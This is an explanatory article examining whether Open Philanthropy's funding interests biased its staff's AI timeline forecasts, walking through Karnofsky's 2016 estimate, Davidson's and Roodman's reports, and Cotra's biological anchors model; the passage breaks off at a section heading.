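# Open Philanthropy's AI timeline reports and the charge that a funder shaped the forecasts

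## The funder, its forecasts and the two opposite charges

Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funds work in global health, farm animal welfare and about a dozen other areas. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Between 2016 and 2023 its staff also published forecasts of when such systems would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, wrote the best known, a 2020 draft report that gave a 50% chance of their arrival by about 2050.

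Critics charge that the funder's own interests biased these forecasts, but they disagree about the direction. Some think the dates are too early because the funder wanted the problem to look urgent. Others think the dates are too late because it wanted to look respectable.

### Whose money, and how much of it

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), but the source of its money did not change. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of its history the organisation operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts its grants since 2014 at about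 $7 billion, overwhelmingly from the couple's Facebook fortune. Moskovitz also donated to OpenAI early on and was one of the first investors in its rival Anthropic, according to a New York Times article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

The new name reflects a wider set of donors. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced it on 18 November 2025, the organisation had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that so far in 2025. Total giving for 2025 was over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so Good Ventures still supplied most of it. Staff also dropped the word "Open" because the organisation, as it grew, had given up its 2014 practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts. As a result, there is less published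 material from later years for checking how staff arrived at their forecast dates.

Coefficient Giving spends far more on AI safety than most other funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026, lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $60 million from the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which would make the foundation the second largest. Coefficient Giving's share, calculated by adding up Manifund's columns, is about 72% of the listed money in 2025 and about 54% of the money expected in 2026. These shares are rough, because Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows.

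Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) covers a slightly different set of grants and shows the same rise, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion on track for 2026. A 2026 forum post, *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, says the organisation gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other actor. Manifund's numbers support that for the smaller funders, but for the largest rivals the multiple is nearer seven in 2025 and four in 2026.

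All of these sums date from after the forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a looser estimate for the relevant period in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), guessing that the organisation held "probably the majority of money in the field". If that is even roughly right, most people who worked on AI safety for a living had some reason to care what its staff believed.

### Why a grantmaker wants a date

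Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for many years, set out the connection between dates and grants in May 2016, as the organisation prepared to make AI risk a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term that the later reports use. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

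- It could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could do, without human help and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

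Neither definition requires consciousness or the full range of human abilities. Transformative AI is therefore a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. The difference matters when comparing forecasts, because a person can consistently expect transformative AI in 2040 and AGI in 2045. The two definitions of transformative AI can also be met at different times, since the first requires an actual upheaval, while most of the second requires only that a system be capable of certain work.

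Karnofsky thought transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the organisation's focus areas, but with a lower priority. So the forecast directly affected the budget. The budget might also influence the forecast, since an organisation that has built a large programme on a belief has a reason to keep holding it.

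A funder's forecast affects what kind of grants it makes as well as how much it gives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI research becomes fully automated within two to ten years. Direct work on the problem matters most at the short end of that range, and money matters most at the long end. Efforts to improve the future assuming no takeover happens probably achieve most if automation is more than ten years off. A funder with a 2050 forecast has time to train students and build up a field slowly, while one with a 2029 forecast has to back people who already know the subject.

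Coefficient Giving's conduct in 2026 fits this. In September the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported that their own AI timeline had shortened and that the organisation had sped up its decisions. It approved one initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. One team now plans specifically for transformative AI within a few years, while the others hedge across a range of dates. Coefficient Giving also sped up because it expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants its grantees to be ready for it.

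### Reports by employees

Open Philanthropy's own employees wrote most of the timeline reports, so the word "commissioned", which people sometimes use for them, fits only loosely. In October 2024 the organisation compiled a list of its staff's main writings on AI. The entries under timelines are Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power of the human brain, Cotra's 2020 report, two 2021 reports by Tom Davidson (one on the track record of earlier technologies, one on explosive economic growth), and Davidson's 2023 model of how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

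Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts in the ordinary sense at least once, when it paid in 2019 for a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform (Prieto 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*).

Whether a forecaster is an outside contractor or an employee affects what sort of influence to look for. A contractor might skew a result to win the next contract. An employee has a manager, a salary and colleagues, and probably shared many of the organisation's assumptions before taking the job. A funder can therefore shape a forecast without pressuring anyone, through whom it hires and which question it gives them.

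The 2024 list also carries a disclaimer that Open Philanthropy has no "institutional view" on AI and that its staff often disagree. That may well be true, but an organisation can tolerate a range of opinions among its staff and still base its grants on one of them.

### How to read a timeline

In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a particular kind of AI arrives. Alexander summarised Cotra's timeline as giving transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. These figures are cumulative, so Cotra put the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2052 at 40%, and the chance of arrival in the rest of the century at a little under 30%. That leaves slightly more than a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never.

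The median, here 2052, is the year by which Cotra gave the event a 50% chance of having happened. It is not a prediction that the event will happen in that year, which need not even be the most likely one. An arrival in 2031 would not have refuted the forecast, since Cotra gave a one in ten chance to that date or an earlier one. Most of the public argument has still been about the median, because a single year is easier to remember and to attack.

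Some of the reports base their forecast years on computation, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and the training computation is the total number of FLOP this takes. Alexander gave the example of a Japanese supercomputer that performs 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, which would need about 300,000 years for a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP. In 2020 one dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $10 million and a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion.

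A forecaster using this method first estimates how much training computation transformative AI would need, then when somebody will be able to pay for it. Three trends bring that date closer: cheaper chips, growing AI budgets, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance. If the computation estimate is ten times too high, the forecast date will be too late by however long these trends take to make up the difference.

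### The two charges

One charge is that Open Philanthropy's interests pulled its forecasts toward dates that were too early. An organisation that gives money to prevent a catastrophe looks more important when the catastrophe seems near. Its staff gain influence, its grantees gain a reason to grow, and other donors feel they should hurry. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, came close to this view in a September 2025 position paper. The paper described the belief that superintelligent AI demands urgent preventive action and cited funding as a sign of that belief's influence, including $336 million from Open Philanthropy for research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). The link between urgency and money is real, but it doesn't show which came first, because people who sincerely expect a disaster soon will also spend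 heavily to prevent it.

The too-late charge is that the funder's wish for respectability pushed its forecasts too far into the future. It comes mostly from inside the AI safety community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, rejected Cotra's method and expected AI sooner, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Disputing the method is different from alleging a motive, but a possible motive is easy to find. In 2016 Karnofsky quoted the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A funder that wanted a hearing from researchers like Ng had some reason to prefer a date around the middle of the century, which is soon enough to justify a grant programme and distant enough not to sound hysterical. On this account, the organisation lost time by making grants as though the field had decades.

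A median forecast near 2050 can attract both charges at once, because it looks alarmist to someone who expects no such AI this century and complacent to someone who expected it by 2030. Both charges assume that the funder's interests influenced the forecasts, but they differ over whether alarm or sobriety served those interests better. The table lists what one would expect to see if each charge were true.

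| Kind of evidence | If interests pulled the dates too early | If interests pulled the dates too late |
|---|---|---|
| The models | Where the data leave a choice open, authors mostly choose the input that brings the date nearer | Authors mostly choose the input that pushes the date back |
| Later errors | AI progress falls behind the forecasts, and authors revise toward later dates | AI progress runs ahead of the forecasts, and authors revise toward earlier dates |
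| Outsiders' numbers | The funder's dates are earlier than those of forecasters with no ties to it | The funder's dates are later than those of such forecasters |
| Insiders' reports | People recall that doubting near dates cost them standing or funding | People recall that they hid or softened a belief in near dates |

If interests didn't bias the forecasts in either direction, the authors' judgment calls should lean both ways, and their errors should resemble those of other informed people at the time.

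### What each kind of evidence leaves open

None of these tests can settle the matter alone, because a biased forecast can still be accurate. Suppose one forecaster names 2030 to please a donor, and another, with no donor to please, works carefully and names 2052. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, the biased forecast will have been the more accurate one. Later events can show how accurate a forecast was, but they provide very little evidence of why the forecaster made it.

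The other tests also have weaknesses. An author whose choices all lead to a later date may sincerely think that each one is correct. Comparing a forecast with outsiders' forecasts is a poor check if the outsiders took their numbers from the funder. Alexander found that the median on Metaculus was also 2052, but added that the forecasters there could have read Cotra's report.

Insiders' recollections are more direct evidence of motive than any model, but they do not always fit either charge. One commenter on the forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality about it. They said they worried that discussing near dates openly would persuade others that AI was important to get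 into without persuading them that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, caution about speeding up AI, rather than a wish for respectability, would help explain why public dates ran later than private ones.

The tests are stronger in combination. Modeling choices that favor later dates prove little by themselves, but they would be harder to explain away if independent forecasters had given earlier dates at the time and people involved remembered being told to keep such dates to themselves.

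## The 2016 judgement of at least 10% within 20 years, and the reports that checked it

Open Philanthropy's forecasting began with Karnofsky's own judgement, four years before the organisation had a model. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) mentions several years of informal discussion and reading on the subject. In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more.

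Both figures are minimums, so someone who gave transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2036 could have agreed with them, and so could someone who gave it 11%. The post gives no median, and a minimum of 10% can really only be wrong by being too high.

### Surveys, friends and a list of unsolved problems

Karnofsky began with surveys of experts, though he gave them little weight. He thought the most useful was one published in 2014 by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who had asked AI researchers when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. For the 10% date, the median answer was 2024 and the average was 2034, which fits Karnofsky's figure. But he suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. Their dates might be too early, because people who take part in such surveys may be unusually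 excited about AI, or too late, because they may have overlooked how fast money and researchers were flowing into the field.

Karnofsky could learn even less from extrapolating trends. The obvious projection was when an affordable computer would match the raw processing power of a human brain. That might already have happened by 2016, and he thought it wasn't much of a guide to what AI could do.

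Karnofsky relied mainly on conversations. His chief technical advisers were three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky described all three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

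Their discussions centred on whether AI progress requires a great many specialised insights or whether a few general methods can produce most of it. Deep learning, in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from data, had recently brought large gains in recognising images, transcribing speech and playing the board game Go, which suggested that general methods might achieve a lot. In a leading image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs like deep learning would be enough for transformative AI.

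The three advisers and three other young researchers then listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI could not. It wasn't clear that the list was long or that any problem on it required decades of trial and error, and many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions. Taken together, the six researchers' guesses implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, the same figure that Karnofsky published.

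An outsider could check very little of this, because the conversations were undocumented and the list was unpublished. Karnofsky conceded that a reader could share his view of the open problems only by becoming an expert or by building the same kind of trust with experts. He had also discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers and found few signs that they thought him unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential too.

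Karnofsky wrote that he could identify no solid justification for going below 10%. But in the same part of the post, he wrote that there was "no solid basis for estimating the likelihood" of transformative AI in the coming decades. If so, 3% was not obviously less justified than 10%. He argued more convincingly that he had looked for contrary evidence where he would expect to find it. He said he could have gone much lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given different odds. It would also have mattered if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers had clearly been decades away from the brain's processing power. He also did not give every strange idea a 10% chance. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less.

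Still, the two checks he ranked highest both depended on the same small group. If this biased the results, the bias was probably toward early dates, since people who choose a career in AI tend to be optimistic about its progress.

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and AI's high ranking depended on this judgement. The detailed models came out in 2020 and 2021, so they can't have been the reason for the original decision. They could only support or undermine it, and by 2020 a very low estimate would have had consequences for staff and grantees. On the other hand, Karnofsky had promised in 2016 that the organisation would keep refining its view of timelines, and an organisation that cared only about protecting the programme could have left the subject alone.

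### Sixty-four years without success

The report that most directly checked the 2016 figure was *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published in March 2021. It estimated the chance of developing AGI that costs no more than a human doing the same work. Davidson asked readers to imagine going into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, and learning each year how much effort had gone into the field and that AGI had not arrived. He then asked what odds of AGI they could reasonably give in 2021.

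Davidson's method produces a prior, a probability to start from before considering more specific evidence. It uses no information about how close existing systems are to AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts this with Cotra's approach, which forecasts when transformative AI will be developed by analogy with the human brain.

The simplest version uses a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every year of research has the same chance of success, and that this chance is unknown and could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After n years of failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success in the next year at 1/(n + 2). By 2020 AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the chance for the next year was 1/66 and the chance of another failure was 65/66. After that failure, the chance of failing again would be 66/67, and so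 on. For the 16 years to 2036, the chance of failing every time is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

Davidson rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project has odds that good. The rule's estimates also depend on the length of each attempt, which is an arbitrary choice. Using months instead of years raises the ten-year chance from 91% to 99%.

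So he let the starting chance vary. If the chance in the first year is 1/N, then after n failures the chance in the next year is

1/(N + n/v),

where v controls how quickly failure changes one's mind. A small v means that a few failures lower the estimate sharply, while a large v means that they hardly move it. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 and mostly used 1, and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. With v at 1, the chance of at least one success in the next m years simplifies to m/(N + n + m − 1). For Laplace's rule that is 16/81, the same 20% as before. For a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it is 16/379, or about 4%.

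Someone who starts with an estimate of 1 in 2 must lower it to 1 in 66 after 64 failures. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 lowers it only to 1 in 364, because they already expected decades of failure. Davidson therefore denied that the long wait for AGI proves it is still far off. In his view, a very low estimate for 2036 has to come mostly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard to begin with.

The result then depends almost entirely on the starting chance. To estimate it, Davidson looked for comparable cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 past successes of scientific and technical research, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. He also used the rate at which mathematicians settle notable conjectures, about 1 in 170 per year, though he considered that the least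 informative comparison. He chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300, and called all the arguments for it fairly weak. That range gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson's final estimate is higher because he also counted attempts in ways other than by calendar year. A year in which the number of researchers grows by 11% arguably contains more attempts than a year in which it barely grows. His central figure rose from 4% to 8% when he counted growth in total research effort, and to 15% when he counted growth in the computation used to develop the largest AI systems. He gave each of the three methods 30% of the initial weight, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built, and then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far.

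His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. By 2100 it was 20%, with a range from 5% to 35%. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, the central estimate for 2036 falls to 4.6%.

### Why the report asked about 2036

Davidson explained in a footnote that he used 2036 to make his result easier to compare with Karnofsky's 2016 statement. Nick Beckstead, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had prompted the investigation, and Karnofsky was among those who commented on it.

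The choice of 2036 has limited importance. The method produces a probability for every year, so the choice only affects which one people quote and could not change the others.

Influence could more plausibly have come through Davidson's important inputs, which were judgement calls. He knew which number readers would compare with his, and he sometimes adjusted the inputs according to whether the resulting probabilities looked reasonable. That is sensible with a method this loose, but it can also pull the result towards an expected answer. He published three academics' reviews of the report and a tool that lets readers enter their own numbers, so the judgement calls were at least public.

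Davidson's central estimate was 8%, slightly below Karnofsky's "at least 10%". Part of the gap arises because Karnofsky was forecasting transformative AI, a broader category that should be somewhat more likely by any given date. Davidson's window was also four years shorter. In the simplest version of his model, with a starting chance of 1 in 300, counting 20 years from 2016 instead of 16 from 2020 raises the answer from about 4% to about 5%. The two figures are compatible after those allowances. But Davidson's range was wide, from 1% to 18%, so his report showed that 10% was reasonable without being able to show that 3% was unreasonable.

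The funder's influence is clearer in the report's choice of question. Karnofsky had estimated the chance of AI arriving fairly soon, and a member of his staff examined whether that estimate was defensible. A funder worried that it was moving too slowly might instead have asked what evidence would justify a median forecast of 2035.

### An economy that becomes infinite in 2047

David Roodman, who also worked for Open Philanthropy, used economic history to study the future in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). He used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019 of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The larger the economy became, the sooner it tended to double again, whereas under exponential growth the doubling time would stay constant.

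Growth of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to 1% of its square reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after another 25 and 8 after another 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the doubling times add up to 100 years, at which point the quantity becomes infinite.

Roodman showed that ordinary economic theory can produce the same pattern. If the world doubles its workers, machines and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples, because every factory can use the same idea at once. The world then has four times as much to invest in the next round, and growth speeds up again. Many standard models exclude this acceleration only by fixing the rate at which technology improves, however rich the world becomes.

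Roodman added random shocks to his equation to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, then simulated thousands of alternative histories. The real record mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Roodman's later technical paper (2026) gives the same median.

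Roodman stressed that infinite output is impossible. He took the result as a sign that human history is unstable and could lead to a boom, a collapse or some mixture of the two. In a version of the model where growth uses up natural resources, the economy takes off and then crashes. The 16-year range also assumes that the equation is right, and there is reason to doubt that. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and growth since 1990 has been slower. Roodman recalled a similar exercise from 1960, in which the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman noted that this projection looked no more possible by 2020, since population growth had peaked in 1968 and then fallen by half.

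Roodman's date of 2047 comes entirely from the shape of past growth. He named AI as the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but his equation contains no information about AI. The date is therefore not a second opinion on Cotra's forecast, even though it is close to her median of about 2050.

### Whether economics rules out fast growth

A year later, another Open Philanthropy report explained why that date could not be taken at face value. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. At about that rate, the economy doubles every two to three years, compared with every 20 to 30 years since 1900, according to the plain-language companion, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021).

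Roodman's model puts the first year of such growth at 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson thought the model was unsuitable for the period after about 1880. Before then, more output meant more food, more people and so more new ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, this feedback ended because people in developed countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2% a year.

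Sufficiently advanced AI could close the loop again, because a richer economy could build more AI systems and those systems could do the research that extra people once did. On this argument, explosive growth depends on AI arriving first. Roodman's 2047 date therefore can't help estimate when AI will arrive, so it gives little support to Cotra's date. Someone trying to defend a date near 2050 would have had good reason not to question the match between the two.

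Davidson also reported evidence against explosive growth. In the most comprehensive expert survey he found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. He gave this limited weight because the respondents did not specialise in long-run forecasting, and the survey didn't show them the 10,000-year record or mention advanced AI. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". He also called stagnation highly plausible, because ideas seem to be getting harder to find and slower population growth will probably slow growth in the number of researchers.

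### How the answers compare

| Work | What it estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, May 2016 | Transformative AI by 2036 | At least 10% |
| Roodman, June 2020 | Year in which modelled output becomes infinite | Median 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063 |
| Davidson, March 2021 | AGI by 2036 | 8%, with a range of 1% to 18% |
| Davidson, March 2021 | AGI by 2100 | 20%, with a range of 5% to 35% |
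| Davidson, June 2021 | Growth above 30% a year by 2100 | Plausible but far from certain |

These answers differ, most widely between Davidson's prior and Cotra's report, which gave transformative AI an almost 80% chance of arriving by 2100. In the growth report, Davidson called Cotra's probabilities "broadly consistent" with plausible priors, citing his own work on priors. That is fair for the 2030s, since Cotra gave a 10% chance by 2031 and Davidson's range for 2036 went up to 18%. But his high-end estimate for 2100 was 35%, less than half of Cotra's figure, so the description is hard to accept for that date.

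Davidson's and Cotra's figures differ but are compatible, because Davidson's prior is a starting point and Cotra added evidence about computing power that he mostly left out. A quarter of the initial weight in his central estimate did go to versions that used Cotra's biological anchors, and those versions gave comparatively high odds for 2036. Without them, his figures would probably have been further from hers. A median near 2050 therefore depends heavily on the anchors and gets little support from the record of past failure.

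The disagreement counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy made its staff produce matching numbers. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence, because people inside the organisation still chose the questions. Karnofsky prompted the growth report, and Cotra, whose dates it was testing, gave Davidson extensive guidance. The report's stated purpose was to check whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss Cotra's probabilities as too high. It did not examine whether they were too low. The report on priors could not have settled that either, because it excluded evidence about how capable AI systems already were. Davidson expected that evidence to make AGI in the next few years look less likely.

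## How the biological anchors report reached a median near 2050

Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to write the report that gave the median near 2050, according to Astral Codex Ten. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when a developer could afford the computation to train it. She defined transformative AI as a single AI model that would speed up economic growth about tenfold once many copies were at work. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25, she told Filan in a 2021 interview.

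Cotra focused on computation partly because it is measurable. Epoch AI, in a visual summary of her report, adds the historical reason that researchers proposed many of deep learning's successful methods decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive.

### When a training run becomes affordable

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t for which

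S(t) × D(t) ≥ R(t).

- S(t) is the number of dollars that a developer will spend on computation for one training run in year t.
- D(t) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys in that year.
- R(t) is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with that year's algorithms.

Better algorithms reduce the requirement over time, so

R(t) = R₀ / 2^((t − 2020)/h),

where R₀ is the requirement with 2020 algorithms and h is the number of years in which it halves. Cotra also set a floor below which R(t) cannot fall, on the view that algorithms can improve only so much.

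Cotra could project spending and chip prices from existing trends. R₀ was much harder to estimate because nobody had trained a transformative model. She based her estimate on the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and the result spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

In the 1990s, writers such as Ray Kurzweil had already estimated the brain's computing power and worked out when a computer that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. Their dates for human-level AI mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought these dates were too early because they left out the computation needed for training. A computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right program, and finding that program takes far more computation than running it once.

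### How much a brain computes

The report started from a central estimate by Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague, that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to match the human brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each carries a signal roughly once a second. Carlsmith counted each signal as 1 to 10 FLOP.

One objection is that the brain is too mysterious for such a simple calculation, and that a lot of computation might happen inside the cells. But there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the activity inside a neuron would have to require more than a thousand times as much computation as a signal at a synapse before it dominated the total. Carlsmith consulted experts, examined many possible sources of extra computation and found most of them implausible. His estimate was still uncertain by a couple of orders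 of magnitude, and Cotra considered it the most important number in her model because every anchor depends on it in some way.

Cotra then raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶. A transformative model might need less computing power than a brain, since it wouldn't have to do everything a person does. But human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for instance, are bulkier and costlier to make than eyes with the same resolution. She judged that the second consideration outweighed the first by about a factor of ten.

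This adjustment has a large effect on the result because a bigger model takes more computation to run and needs more training data. Cotra estimated that a tenfold increase in the model's computing power raises the training computation about a hundredfold.

### Three anchors based on neural networks

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that treat the transformative model as a very large version of the neural networks of 2020. All three use the same formula:

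training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the model's computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F is the 10¹⁶ just described. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. She put P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, based on the usual ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from. In one of her examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so doubling the parameters raises the data requirement by about 74%.

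H is the effective horizon length, or how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A language model predicting the next word gets that feedback almost at once. A program playing StarCraft, a strategy video game, may have to play for ten minutes before it wins or loses. In evolution, the equivalent wait is the years an animal takes to reproduce or fail to. Because the formula multiplies by H, training with a horizon of one year takes about 30 million times as much computation as training with a horizon of one second.

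Cotra's argument for long horizons began from how slowly AI systems learned. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human. Evolution seems to have produced that ability by selecting among animals over many generations, each lasting months or years. Training a model to learn efficiently might therefore also need feedback over months or years.

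AI systems of 2020 had shown little of this ability, but Cotra didn't think that proved much. By her estimate, training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person would have cost about $200 million, and nobody had a good reason to pay that.

There are also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A model might learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together, or apply skills learned on short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, yet played well in games of about 20 minutes.

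Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She showed how sensitive it is to assumptions with a simple model in which training covers a range of timescales, starting with the shortest. The effective horizon is 4.4 years if each timescale takes 20% of the remaining training data, but 15 minutes if each takes 80%. She began the project leaning towards thinking that long horizons would dominate, and ended it very unsure.

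She therefore divided the range into three anchors:

- Short horizons run from one second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP.
- Medium horizons run from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours. The median requirement is about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
- Long horizons run from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year. The median requirement is about 10³⁸ FLOP.

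The central values above give a rough check on the medium anchor. With a horizon of 32,000 seconds and about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, the formula gives 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's median is about seven times lower. She used ranges for every input, including K and α, while this check uses single values.

### The genome, a lifetime and all of evolution

The genome anchor is a variant of the long-horizon anchor that requires less compute. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, far less than the brain it helps to build. Evolution selected for good genomes without setting each connection in the brain separately. If AI researchers could do something similar, they would need only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters and much less data. The median compute requirement would then be about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, even with horizons of one to 32 years.

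Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact system. She took more seriously the idea that the genome shows how much of a model's training has to involve long horizons, but she had evidence against that too. If that idea were right, a model that quickly learned new video games would have cost a little over $2 million to train, and nobody had managed to train one despite various attempts.

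The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary, because existing AI systems learned much less efficiently than children. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, had trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience and could only play StarCraft.

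Cotra also used a market argument to rule out the lowest compute requirements. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

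At the other extreme, the evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by a typical population of 10²¹ tiny animals, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as much as a nematode worm. This gave 10⁴¹ FLOP. She believed engineers would need less computation than evolution used, because its populations were far larger than the search needed and its feedback was noisy. She still didn't lower the estimate, partly because she might have undercounted elsewhere, and described this as "an easy fudge".

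### Why the weights came out as they did

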